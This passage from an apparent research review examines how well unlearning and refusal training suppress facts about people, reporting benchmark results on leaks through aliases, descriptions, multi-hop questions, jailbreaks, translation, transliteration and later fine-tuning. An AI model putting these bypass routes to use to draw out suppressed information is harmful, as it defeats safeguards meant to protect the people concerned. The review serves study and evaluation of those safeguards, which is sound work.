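| Phi-3, instruction only | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 9% |

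The neighbouring score fell from 85.3 to 45.6 under refusal tuning, a large loss for suppressing one name. Light tuning avoided most of that loss but suppressed much less. According to Jin and colleagues, refusal tuning and plain instructions usually lead the model to refuse, whereas NPO tends to make it give a wrong answer. So although NPO's scores suggest a better trade-off, it would not help someone who complained because a chatbot had invented things about them.

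Refusal tuning had no effect on Phi-3, a smaller open model from Microsoft. Its neighbouring score did not change either, which suggests that the training hardly altered the model's behaviour. Testing the refusals on Llama 3 would not have revealed this.

Jin and colleagues also removed between 10 and 50 people at once and report that refusal tuning stayed stable and had no significant effect on neighbouring knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with the loss of nearly half the neighbouring score when they removed one person at a time. They also found that fine-tuning only the early layers of the network suppressed more knowledge of the person and left neighbouring facts intact. One explanation they offer is that changes in those layers distort the meaning of key words connected with the person. If so, the effect might depend heavily on those words appearing in the question, though they did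 not test this.

### Instructions and detectors

In the instruction-only rows, the refusal comes from an instruction in the prompt, and the model's weights are unchanged. On Llama 3 this outdid refusal tuning on all three kinds of test, with the widest gap on unfinished sentences (0.69 against 0.15). This makes sense because an instruction to behave as if one had forgotten Stephen King can apply to any text that follows, while training on questions shows the model only questions. But the instruction lowered the neighbouring score almost as much as the training did, so Llama 3 must have applied it too broadly. Jin and colleagues attribute the weak result on Phi-3 to that model following instructions less well.

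In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report more recent figures for refusals outside the weights. They used TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers first fine-tune a model on these questions, so they know exactly where its knowledge of the authors came from, and then make it stop answering questions about some of the authors, called the forget set. Here the model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the forget set was 10% of the authors. The table gives the share of questions about the forget set that each safeguard recognised, before and after the researchers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a refusal.

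| Safeguard | Recognised before attack | Recognised after attack |
|---|---|---|
| In-context unlearning | 77.8% | 31.4% |
| Plain prompt | 72.0% | 49.0% |
| Filter prompt | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Separate guardrail | 96.8% | 95.6% |
| Yang and colleagues' own method | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The guardrail follows a 2024 proposal by Pratiksha Thaker and others. The attacks barely affected the guardrail or the filter prompt, while the plain prompt lost almost a third of its detections and in-context unlearning lost more than half. A plausible reason is that deciding whether a question concerns a listed author is simpler than answering it while obeying a prohibition, and the rest of the user's text has less influence on that decision.

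These detection rates probably overstate how well the safeguards work. An author whom the model knows only from 20 training questions has no nickname, famous sister or successor in office, so there are few ways to refer to him without his name. The paper's measure of retained knowledge is also uninformative here, because all four existing safeguards get exactly the untreated model's score, 7.456. This suggests that the measure does not count questions about other authors that a safeguard refused by mistake. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, which did count such mistakes, an instruction reduced the score on neighbouring questions by nearly half.

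Yang and colleagues' own method combines a change to the weights with a check on the answer, and its trigger is neither the name nor the form of the question. A language model derives the probability of each possible next token *v* from a raw score *z*. The researchers combine these raw scores into a single number, the free energy:

E = −T · log Σ exp(z_v / T)

The sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary, and T is a constant. Higher raw scores give lower energy. The researchers treat low energy as a sign that the model has a definite answer, and high energy as a sign that it is producing words more or less at random. They fine-tune the model until answers about forgotten authors have energy above one limit and answers about everyone else have energy below another. When someone later asks a question, the software averages the energy of the highest-energy tokens in the answer. If the average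 is above a threshold midway between the two limits, the software replaces the answer with a refusal.

The model therefore refuses when it has no confident answer, which should make the refusal less sensitive to wording. The score on the retained authors fell only slightly, from 7.456 to 7.433. In principle, the model could also refuse questions about obscure people it never learned about. That might be welcome in a chatbot that tends to invent crimes for them, but it would not prevent inventions that the model produces with confidence.

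### Whether more varied training questions help

Several of these results could partly depend on the choice of test questions. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) make this complaint about the whole field in *Position*. They surveyed 72 papers on unlearning from 2024 and found that 82% evaluated their methods with fixed forget and retain sets. Almost half used one of five popular benchmarks, including TOFU.

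Thaker and colleagues object that benchmark questions usually concern either forgotten or retained material, while real questions may involve both. For example, a user might ask where Nora Velbrick, the invented mayor of Tarn Hollow, and her predecessor were born. They also object that developers can end up fitting a method to the test questions, particularly if the benchmark doesn't hold any back. They deliberately assumed a harmless user who asks ordinary questions in English and stays on topic. Even so, they report that small changes to popular benchmarks brought out supposedly forgotten information, or revealed much greater damage to retained knowledge than the original scores showed.

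This criticism applies only partly to RETURN, because Liu and colleagues tested the model on questions it had not seen in training. But GPT-4 wrote both the training and test questions, so they may be similar in style, and the people in the retain set have no special link to the protected ones.

A natural response is to train on more kinds of question. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, using a new dataset called SUITE. It covers four topics: the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness, and the conservatorship (legal guardianship) of the singer Britney Spears. For each topic, they chose 25 facts and wrote direct questions, reversed questions, and indirect questions that don't name the topic. Every question has ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions. Different language models wrote the training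 and test versions, so that a method could not succeed by learning one model's writing habits.

They count a fact as forgotten only if no version of the question brings it out, whereas the earlier benchmarks average over questions. A person who wants a false claim suppressed would presumably prefer this stricter standard, since one wording that brings out the claim is enough to spread it.

For the Challenger disaster, Peleg and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model once on a narrow set of questions and once on the full set. The methods GradDiff, NPO and PDU push the model away from its old answers. JensUn and the researchers' own JensUn++ train it towards a refusal, and RMU pushes the model's activations on the forgotten topic in a random direction.

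| Method | Facts recovered, narrow training | Facts recovered, varied training | Retained questions correct, narrow | Retained questions correct, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 100% | 100% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| GradDiff | 16% | 4% | 23.8% | 45.2% |
| JensUn | 12% | 0% | 45.7% | 49.1% |
| NPO | 96% | 12% | 40.8% | 39.8% |
| PDU | 92% | 36% | 39.5% | 46.8% |
| RMU | 100% | 100% | 46.9% | 49.8% |
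| JensUn++ | 4% | 0% | 47.1% | 50.5% |

Varied training improved forgetting for every method except RMU, and for most of them it also reduced the damage to other knowledge. It is less clear that varied training cures dependence on format, because the narrow set already contained the ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions of each direct question. The full set added reversed questions and a much wider range of material that the model should keep answering about.

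Most of the improvement in NPO and PDU came on reversed questions. After narrow training, these questions drew out 92% of the facts from each model. When the training included reversed questions, they drew out 0% from NPO and 24% from PDU. This shows that a developer can close a gap by training on that kind of question, which is useful but not a general solution.

The indirect questions are a better test, since they appeared in neither training set. The share of facts that came out through direct or indirect questions fell from 28% to 12% for NPO, from 24% to 20% for PDU and from 80% to 68% for RMU. So the benefit did carry over to an unfamiliar format, unevenly and sometimes only slightly. (JensUn and JensUn++ were already at zero.)

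Other parts of the training mattered about as much as the variety. Peleg and colleagues paired each forgotten question with a retained one in the same form. For example, they paired a question about how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart with one about how many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish the 100 metres. Without the pairing, recovery rose from 4% to 40% for GradDiff and from 36% to 72% for PDU. JensUn++ also trains the model to refuse partway through an answer. When the researchers removed that step, 48% of the facts came back, even though the questions were just as varied.

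After narrow training with RMU, the model produced gibberish in response to all ten harmless test questions containing the word "Challenger", including questions about the Dodge car and the deepest point in the ocean. When the researchers wrote "challenger" with a small *c*, it gave fluent answers, though often incorrect ones. The failure depended on spelling, much like a string match, even though the training had changed the model's weights. This test involved gibberish about a shuttle's name rather than refusals about a person, but it shows that training a model does not guarantee that it will respond to meaning.

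### Refusing about one part of a life

In these experiments, the Jobs and Spears topics come closest to Volokh's proposal to block a particular assertion instead of a person's name, because the model should stop discussing Jobs's illness or Spears's guardianship but still discuss the person. Peleg and colleagues removed all four topics from the small Llama model one after another and then tested each. With JensUn++, the share of facts recovered fell from 88% to 0% for Jobs's illness and from 92% to 12%, or three facts out of 25, for Spears's guardianship. The suppression scores under the strict standard are 1 for Jobs and 0.87 for Spears.

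The model lost little accuracy on other facts about the same two people. Its accuracy stayed at 52% for Jobs and fell from 36% to 32% for Spears. Other methods did worse, scoring between 28% and 44% for Jobs and between 16% and 24% for Spears. A model can therefore be trained to refuse questions about some facts in a person's biography with little effect on its answers about the rest, at least when the model is small and the person is very famous.

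The treated model still made mistakes. Before the treatment, it could name the college friend who went to India with Jobs in 1974. Afterwards it refused, although the trip had nothing to do with Jobs's illness. Yet it correctly gave his salary of one dollar on returning to Apple. There is no obvious reason to
 refuse one question and answer the other, and Peleg and colleagues acknowledge that it remains difficult to draw the boundary for facts this close to the forgotten topic.

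Someone also has to supply examples that show the model which questions to refuse and which to answer. In the Challenger experiment, narrow training included no questions about the shuttle's earlier career. Afterwards, the model treated with JensUn++ answered none of the test questions on that subject correctly, compared with 44% for the untreated model, and it refused to give the year of the shuttle's first flight. After varied training, it got 36% right. For a single topic, Peleg and colleagues used up to 450 pairs of forgotten and retained questions, which language models wrote and people checked. A name block needs one line in a file, so reducing collateral refusals this way takes more work for each person on the list.

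What a model says in place of a forgotten answer matters especially when the question is about a real person. Across the four topics, GradDiff produced gibberish on 84% of forgotten questions and JensUn on 77%, while JensUn++ produced none. NPO's answers were more often readable, but one about Spears's crisis in 2007 contained an invented sexual scandal. The usual measure counts that answer as successful forgetting because it omits the true fact, even though it is the kind of statement that leads people to complain about chatbots.

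A model that consistently refuses to answer questions about a topic may still hold the information. When Peleg and colleagues removed the four topics together from Ministral, a small model from the French company Mistral, JensUn++ reduced recovery to zero. They then fine-tuned the model on only the retained questions, which contain none of the forgotten facts, and recovery rose to 23%. At least some of the information must still have been in the weights. Later training that a company might do for unrelated reasons could therefore weaken a refusal that had initially passed every test.

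## Experiments with misspelled names, aliases and descriptions

Most questions in the experiments described so far used the person's canonical name. Mahmood and colleagues ran the fullest test of questions that omit it. They found that a change to a model's weights can carry over, with some loss, from a person's name to aliases and descriptions, though they measured recovery rather than refusals.

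### Weakening a person's signature

Mahmood and colleagues turned 604 facts about 11 music acts, including Beyoncé, Eminem and Queen, into 5,824 prompts. Some prompts ask for a fact, some ask the model to confirm one, and some contain a false claim. The researchers ran the prompts through the model and computed a signature for each act, defined as the average difference between the model's activations on prompts about that act and on other prompts. The other prompts included ones about the remaining acts, so Beyoncé's signature had to distinguish her from Taylor Swift as well as from unrelated topics.

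They then added what they call a capsule, a small piece of software that alters activations while the model runs. It splits an activation into a part that points along the signature and a part at right angles to it, and weakens only the part along the signature. How strongly it acts depends on *z*, the number of standard deviations by which the activation matches the signature more closely than usual:

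strength = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.6 × (z − 3)))

The strength is below 0.01 at z = 0, 0.5 at z = 3, and about 0.96 at z = 5. Text unrelated to the person should therefore pass through almost unchanged.

A capsule stops working when someone removes it, so the researchers also trained its effect into the model's weights. Whenever the capsule triggered, they recorded the prompt, the answer with the capsule and the untreated model's answer. They then used LoRA to fine-tune the model to prefer the capsule's answer over the untreated one. They also penalised the model for giving probability to tokens from the person's name and for changing its behaviour on harmless prompts.

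The published prompt templates all contain the person's name. If the fine-tuned model also reveals less when a question uses a nickname, the effect must have spread to prompts without the name. But the penalty on name tokens could more simply explain part of any such effect. A model that has learned not to print "Beyoncé" will avoid printing it however the user words the question, much as a filter that matches the name in the output would block it.

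### Nine families of question

The researchers put nine families of question to Llama-3.1-8B before and after the treatment:

- Direct questions ask for a profile of the person by name.
- Alias questions use a nickname, stage name or shortened name.
- Description questions give a role, a genre or achievements.
- Relation clues mention songs, collaborators or other connections, as in a quiz.
- Masked names hide all or part of the name but leave the context.
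- Mixed questions combine a clue to the listed person with a question about somebody else.
- Instruction pressure adds a demand for a specific, factual answer to an indirect clue.
- Multilingual questions give an indirect clue and ask for the answer in another language.
- Multi-turn questions introduce the clue gradually, in the form of a dialogue.

The last column of the table gives the suppression score when only answers containing the person's name or a known alias count as recovery.

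| Question | Recovery before | Recovery after | Suppression score | Score for naming the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 39.75% | 5.04% | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Direct | 77.14% | 12.86% | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Relation clue | 79.00% | 15.53% | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Alias | 88.89% | 22.47% | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Description | 69.71% | 21.26% | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Multilingual | 84.46% | 32.81% | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Instruction pressure | 69.73% | 34.05% | 0.51 | 0.41 |
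| Masked name | 40.00% | 21.67% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Multi-turn | 41.85% | 23.50% | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Replacing the name with an alias lowered the suppression score from 0.83 to 0.75, and replacing it with a description lowered it to 0.70. If the treatment had worked only on the spelling of the name, both scores should have been close to zero. The low scores for multilingual and multi-turn questions are harder to interpret because those questions also used an indirect clue instead of the name, and the figures do not separate the effect of the clue from the effect of the language or the dialogue.

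Mahmood and colleagues count an answer as a recovery if it contains the person's name or an alias, or at least 15% of a list of keywords about the person. They also count it if the model gives an average probability of at least 2% to words associated with the person over the first eight tokens, whether or not it prints them. They call the rule intentionally permissive. Under this rule, a refusal such as "I can't help with inquiries about Beyoncé", the kind Liu and colleagues trained their model to give, would count as a recovery. An answer to an alias question could also count just by repeating the alias.

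Replacing the name with a description appears to weaken the treatment more when only answers that name the person are counted. The share of such answers fell from 61.43% to 1.43% on direct questions, which include the name, but only from 18.75% to 9.66% on descriptions. Given only a description, the treated model therefore still identified and named the person about half as often as before. Neither measure is clearly better, because the broad rule counts answers that reveal nothing and the narrow one misses answers that recount someone's career without naming them. The weakening could be anywhere from modest to large.

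### Methods that depend more on the name

Mahmood and colleagues compared their method with four others. SimNPO is a variant of NPO, LUNAR and ReGLU change how the model represents the forgotten material, and OPT-OUT is a method for unlearning whole entities. The table shows recovery under the broad rule.

| Model | Direct | Alias | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 77.14% | 88.89% | 69.71% |
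| OPT-OUT | 72.73% | 73.94% | 52.53% |
| SimNPO | 84.85% | 87.88% | 85.86% |
| LUNAR | 78.79% | 69.70% | 71.21% |
| ReGLU | 54.55% | 93.94% | 81.82% |
| Mahmood and colleagues' method | 12.86% | 22.47% | 21.26% |

OPT-OUT, SimNPO and LUNAR barely suppressed even direct questions on this model, with suppression scores of 0.06, −0.10 and −0.02, so their high recovery on aliases cannot be due to the missing name. They are three of the four methods that appear to fail on indirect questions, while the fifth appears to succeed. The researchers acknowledge that they had not tuned the methods for such tests.

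ReGLU is more informative. It scored 0.29 on direct questions, −0.06 on aliases and −0.17 on descriptions, as one would expect if the change depends on the canonical name. The narrower measure supports this for aliases, where the score fell to 0.36 from 0.73 on direct questions, but not for descriptions, where ReGLU scored 0.78 because the model named the person in only 4.04% of answers. Most of the recovery that the broader measure counted on descriptions must therefore have been keywords or token probabilities. ReGLU also raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on harmless text by 51%, so some of the model's odd behaviour may come from general damage.

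The published percentages for direct questions are consistent with 70 questions for the untreated model and the researchers' own method, but with 66 for the other four. The comparison may therefore not have used identical questions, so differences of a few points are weak evidence. The gap between 54.55% and 93.94% for ReGLU is too large to be explained by this mismatch.

### How far the result extends

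The work is a preprint, and its 11 targets are all famous musicians, who appear often in the training data. To save memory, the researchers used models with weights rounded to 4 bits, and results could differ at full precision.

The method also did less well on questions that other people had written. Four of the acts appear in Jin and colleagues' benchmark, which scores answers by their overlap with the correct ones. The average overlap fell from 0.742 to 0.362 on plain questions, a suppression score of 0.51, and from 0.788 to 0.601 on unfinished sentences, a score of 0.24. Overlap is a different measure from the recovery rule, so 0.51 is not directly comparable with 0.83. Still, about half of the overlap on plain questions remained after the treatment, even though the questions include the names.

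A model that stops naming somebody may still strongly associate other words with them. After treatment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama never printed the target's name in the main test, but early in its answers it gave words associated with the person about three times as much probability as before. In the 8-billion-parameter version, that probability fell to about 5% of its original value. Mahmood and colleagues treat this measure as an indirect sign of what the model retains, not as proof that the information is gone.

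Suppressing related musicians might be an unavoidable side effect of covering aliases and descriptions. "Pop singer" describes both a listed person and many others, so a change broad enough to cover the description may suppress the others too. A developer would need to know how often this happens before using the method for a private citizen with a common job and surname.

### Reaching a person through another fact

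A user can also ask a multi-hop question, in which identifying the person is only an intermediate step. To answer "In which country was the mayor of Tarn Hollow born?", the model has to identify the mayor as Nora Velbrick, recall her birthplace, and then work out which country it is in.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Chains*, made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn 523 individual facts and then asked multi-hop questions that depended on them. The facts came from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, and were not all about people. One method trained the model towards "I don't know" while also training it on facts it should keep. Afterwards, the correct answer was the model's top prediction for 65.4% of direct questions, down from 99.2%, but still for 90.3% of multi-hop questions, down from 98.1%. The suppression scores are 0.34 and 0.08 respectively.

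This measure is based on the model's predictions, so it can detect knowledge even when the model refuses to answer. The researchers also compared the text of the answers with the correct ones and found a similar gap, with scores of 0.38 and 0.18. Scores on multi-hop questions about facts the model was meant to keep also fell by about 3 points, so part of the small drop on questions about facts it was meant to forget was probably general damage to the model.

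A model can give the correct answer without following the chain. In one example from Choi and colleagues, the question was which continent a French sports team's home country is in. The untreated model wrongly placed the team in the United Kingdom and still answered "Europe". When there are few possible answers, a model can answer correctly without knowing the step that the developer wanted to remove.

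Choi and colleagues proposed a remedy that works out who or what the question refers to before deciding whether to refuse. OpenAI's GPT-4o breaks the question into simpler ones, and the original model, which has not unlearned anything, answers each of them. If the unlearned model assigns any of those answers a low enough probability, the software treats this as a sign of forgotten material and declines to reply. With the "I don't know" method, this cut the multi-hop figure from 90.3% to 6.7%, but also cut the figure for retained questions from 95.4% to 80.8%.

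Asked about "the mayor of Tarn Hollow", such a system would first let the original model produce the name "Nora Velbrick" and then apply the restriction to her. This is a sensible way to handle indirect references, but the developer has to keep running a model that still contains all its information about her, which would not satisfy someone who wanted the data erased.

More recent results are mixed. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) counts refusals separately from the success of unlearning, which few researchers do. It tests Llama 3 on facts about places, films and people. In the table, a higher score for direct or multi-hop questions means that the model revealed less of the forgotten fact, and a higher retained score means that it kept more of its other knowledge.

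| Method | Direct | Multi-hop | Retained | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 0.074 | 0.112 | 0.728 | 0% |
| NPO | 0.635 | 0.406 | 0.938 | 0% |
| Preference training (UL-DPO) | 0.628 | 0.380 | 0.783 | 11.0% |
| In-context unlearning | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.273 | 71.5% |
| NEDS, the researchers' own method | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.698 | 0% |

In-context unlearning, which works through the prompt and doesn't change the weights, was the only method that made the model refuse most of the time. The model refused nearly all the multi-hop questions, but the retained score fell by more than half. Refusing indirect questions is of little use when the model refuses almost everything. NEDS did much better on both counts without any refusals, so the model must have been giving some other answer in place of the forgotten fact. If the fact concerns a real person, that answer could be another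 falsehood about them.

In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, a benchmark from August 2026, Qian, Zhang and colleagues applied six unlearning methods to three models and scored correct answers with the same formula as the suppression score. One of their six types of multi-hop question replaces the subject of a fact with an alias. The alias lowered the score in 11 of the 18 combinations of model and method, by 0.22 at most. In the other seven it made almost no difference or raised the score, in three cases by more than 0.5. Mahmood and colleagues' figures show a drop of 0.08 for aliases, well within this range.

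Chain questions of the kind in *Breaking Chains* scored lower than direct ones in 10 of the 18 combinations, so the large gap from 2024 does not hold generally. Other types of reasoning could have a larger effect. With gradient ascent, which trains a model to make its old answers less likely, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.72 on direct questions, 0.69 on aliases and 0.33 on questions it could answer by ruling out alternatives. Qian and colleagues did not count refusals, and their facts include the plot of the Harry Potter books, so these figures are better evidence of hidden knowledge than of whether a chatbot would refuse to discuss a private individual.

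### When a description reaches anyone

A model can link a person to a description of them in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues showed that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A". GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name him when asked who her son is.

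If most of a model's training text about Nora Velbrick gives her name before her office, the model may be able to state her office but not name the mayor of Tarn Hollow. A user who describes her only as the mayor would then get neither the facts about her nor the refusal.

Attempts to suppress a fact can also affect the two directions differently. Dahal and colleagues trained only on direct questions, and reversed questions then had the lowest score of any question type for five of their eight methods. With NPO, reversed questions scored 0.209 and direct questions scored 0.635. Peleg and colleagues saw the same weakness in NPO after narrow training. If a model stores "the mayor is Velbrick" partly separately from "Velbrick is the mayor", training it on one will not reliably change the other.

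How often training text names people also seems to matter. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English Wikipedia after marking every passage that mentions a given person, place or other entity, whether by name or only as "he" or "the 47th president". Among facts that appeared in more than 1,000 passages, those their 1-billion-parameter model got right had a higher share of passages naming both the subject and the answer than those it got wrong. The difference was slight for less common facts and absent for the rarest, where nearly all the mentions were explicit anyway. This is a correlation, and Gottesman and colleagues suggest testing it by replacing indirect mentions with names before training. But it fits the idea that models attach facts more firmly to a name than to a description.

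Identifying people from clues is hard for models even with no refusal in place. In *IRC-Bench*, Aperstein, Moran and Apartsin (2026) took passages based on recorded life stories, removed the name of a person, place, organisation or event, and asked models to supply it. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, identified 24% of the people, compared with 45% of the organisations. Llama-3.1-8B, the model in Mahmood and colleagues' main experiment, identified 15% of the people. Some of the passages may contain too little information, since GPT-4o rated only 42% of a sample of 500 as certainly or probably identifiable.

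An obscure person may therefore appear well protected only because the model cannot identify them from the description. The suppression score does not help here, because its formula divides by zero if the untreated model recovers nothing, and one or two answers can change the score greatly if that model recovers very little. Testing on famous musicians avoids this problem but provides little evidence about obscure people, such as a small-town mayor.

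A developer also can't count on a model continuing to miss the descriptions it misses now. After Aperstein and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on similar passages, its exact matches across all types rose from 14% to 39%, even though none of the people or places in the test appeared in the fine-tuning data. Much of the knowledge was already in the model, and fine-tuning made it better at using it. A new version of a chatbot could likewise start recognising descriptions that the old one missed, without being trained on any new information about the person.

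### What web search changes

A chatbot with web search can look up the mayor of Tarn Hollow and find a page that names her. The reversal curse doesn't prevent this, because Berglund and colleagues found that models can reverse a statement when it is in the text they are given. Obscurity protects her much less when a single local news page is enough to identify her.

The page could make a refusal more or less likely. It puts her canonical name into the text that the model reads, which might trigger a refusal that the description alone would not. But it may also supply the facts that the developer removed from the weights.

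The closest experiment suggests that looking things up does not always help. Aperstein and colleagues had software select five candidates from a fixed database for each passage, and GPT-4.1-mini then chose among them or suggested another. It got 20% exactly right, compared with 26% from the passage alone. The right answer was among the five candidates only about a third of the time, and wrong candidates could lead the model away from a correct guess. The experiment did not use web search, however, and a long reminiscence is much harder to look up than an office with one holder. None of these experiments gave web access to a model that refuses to discuss a person or has been made to unlearn one, so it is unclear which effect would be larger.

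### Misspelled names

No published test appears to measure how often a model still refuses questions about a listed person when the user misspells the name. The closest is the set of masked-name questions in Mahmood and colleagues' experiment, but some of these replace the whole name with a placeholder, which is quite different from misspelling it.

Research on how models read words gives some reason to expect a trained refusal to survive small misspellings of a name. In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), Kaplan and colleagues found that models combine the fragments of a word into a single representation, and can do this even when the word has a typo or the researchers split it in an unusual place. If a model produces much the same activation for "Norah Velbrik" as for "Nora Velbrick", a refusal that depends on that activation should apply to both.

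Their work was about words in general, but a rare surname may be a harder case. A model that has seen "Velbrick" only a few times has less information for correcting the misspelling "Velbrik", which could also be someone else's real name. The effect of a single capital letter in Peleg and colleagues' "Challenger" test is another reason for caution.

If the model does not recognise the misspelled name at all, it has no stored facts to reveal, although it may still make some up. The greater risk is a partial match, close enough to retrieve stored facts about the person but too weak to trigger the refusal. The capsule's formula shows how this could happen. The capsule acts at half strength at z = 3, but its strength would fall to about 0.17 if a misspelling lowered the match to z = 2. Only a direct test could show whether the model could still retrieve the person's biography at that point.

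## Experiments with translation, role-play and multi-turn conversation

Translating a question can change how a person's name is written. Most languages that use the Latin alphabet keep a foreign name as it is, sometimes with an ending added, so a German or Turkish question about Nora Velbrick will usually still contain those letters. Latvian is an exception because it respells foreign names by sound. Russian and Hindi normally transliterate the name, which replaces every character. Even the "о" in "Нора" is a different character from the Latin "o", although the two look identical. If a model refuses a question in German but answers it in Russian, the cause could be the language, the altered name or both.

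### A refusal trained in one language

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, tested how far a trained refusal carries over to other languages. They used Google's Gemini to translate TOFU, a benchmark of English questions about 200 invented authors, into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught models facts about these authors in one or more of the languages, then trained the models to prefer a refusal such as "I'm not sure" to the correct answer for questions about either of two authors. They repeated this with five random pairs of authors.

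A separate language model judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer. The score therefore measures whether the correct answer was recovered and does not distinguish a refusal from a wrong answer, although the sample replies in the paper are refusals.

The table gives suppression scores for Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, after it had learned the facts in all five languages. Before the refusal training, the model scored at least 92 out of 100 in each language.

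| Refusal trained in | English questions | German | Turkish | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| German | 0.41 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Turkish | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Russian | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Chinese | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.90 |

The refusal worked well in the language of training and much less well in other languages. The score was 0.30 to 0.53 between two languages that use the Latin alphabet and at most 0.22 between languages with different scripts.

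Xiang and colleagues chose the languages to separate the effect of sharing an alphabet with English from the effect of sharing a language family. German shares both, Turkish only the alphabet, Russian only the family, and Chinese neither. They conclude that both matter. In this table the alphabet seems to matter more, since a refusal trained in English carried over much better to Turkish than to Russian, by a margin larger than the reported uncertainty. Google's Gemma 2 showed the same order in a single run, with higher scores (0.93 for Turkish, 0.72 for German, 0.40 for Russian and 0.12 for Chinese).

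One possible reason is that the authors' names keep their spelling in German and Turkish. But these languages also share book titles, place names and many other words with English, and some TOFU questions identify an author by birthplace and date of birth instead of by name. The description of the translation step doesn't mention names, so Gemini may have left some of them in Latin letters in the Russian and Chinese questions. The experiment therefore mostly tests plain translation in German and Turkish, and an unknown mixture of translation and transliteration in Russian and Chinese.

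A refusal trained in one language can carry over to another, even if the model hardly knows the facts in the first. When Xiang and colleagues taught Qwen the facts only in Turkish, it scored 99 on Turkish questions and 11 on English ones. Refusal training in English still lowered the Turkish score by 55 points. The same training lowered the score of a model taught in Russian by only 10 points, from 95 to 85, and had no effect on a model taught in Chinese.

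The researchers also compared the model's activations before and after the refusal training. The early and middle layers, where a question and its translation have similar activations, had changed little. Most of the change was in the last layers, where the model turns content into the words of a particular language. That would explain why a refusal in one language leaves the facts available in another. The researchers then calculated the typical change from English questions about other authors and reversed it. Qwen recovered about half of its lost score in English and Gemma about 90%. Both also recovered some of the facts in other languages, so the training had evidently suppressed the facts rather than erased them. These recoveries are upper estimates, because the researchers tuned the strength of the reversal on the forgotten questions. The method also requires access to the model's internals.

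### Changing only the script

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, covered far more languages. Their benchmark has 174 language-script pairs, counting a language with two writing systems twice. They taught three small models facts from TOFU and another benchmark in one language at a time, then applied three unlearning methods in the same language, none of which trains refusals. They measured how much probability the model assigned to the correct answer, which is evidence of remaining knowledge regardless of what the model would have replied.

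Their measure of removal resembles the suppression score but allows for lucky guesses by subtracting the probability from a model that never learned the facts:

removal = 1 − (treated − never taught) ÷ (untreated − never taught)

A value above 100% means that the treated model gave the correct answer even less probability than a model that had never learned it.

| Measure | SimNPO | GradDiff | RMU |
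|---|---|---|---|
| Removed, same language | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
| Removed, question translated | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Removed, question and answer translated | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removed | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

The last two rows show that removal was uneven across languages, although the averages look fairly good. After RMU in one language, three quarters of what the model had learned typically remained in the worst other language. Most of the languages with poor removal have little training text, but Russian and Chinese also appear repeatedly, and Russian was the worst language for 27 of the 70 RMU models. The averages may also understate the effect of transliteration, because 121 of the 174 pairs use the Latin alphabet.

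Another part of the study allows a rough comparison of scripts. The researchers taught each model the facts in six languages, applied SimNPO in three of them, and measured how much of the knowledge remained in the other three. On average across the three models and every choice of three languages, 31% remained when all six languages used the Latin alphabet, and 46% remained when the six were English, Spanish, Arabic, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. The two groups of languages differ in more than script, but the result agrees with the pattern in the Qwen table.

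The clearest test of transliteration uses Hindi, which speakers normally write in the Devanagari script but can also write in Latin letters. Skow and colleagues made models unlearn facts using Hindi questions in one script, then asked the same questions in the other, with the answers always in Devanagari. One question asked what genre the invented author Kalkidan Abera writes in. After unlearning with the Latin-letter version, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 for that version, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for the Devanagari version, in which her name is also in Devanagari.

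Over 16 runs with 318 facts, unlearning lowered the probability of the correct answer far more when the question was in the script used for unlearning. The difference on a logarithmic scale was 6.05 for SimNPO and 8.26 for RMU. If these are natural logarithms, they correspond to factors of about 420 and 3,900. Changing the script can therefore undo much of the unlearning even when the words stay the same. But the script changed for the whole question, including the name. Testing a Devanagari question with "Kalkidan Abera" in Latin letters could show how much of the effect depends on the name.

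Misinformation can also spread across languages inside a model, according to Skow and colleagues' account of Lu and Koehn's *Learn and Unlearn* (2025). If so, a false story about Velbrick that a model learned from English text could appear in its Polish answers, where an English refusal might not stop it. Xiang and colleagues report that Lu and Koehn saw similar transfer between languages with two other ways of changing a model, so the pattern is probably not limited to refusal training.

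### A study that found few leaks

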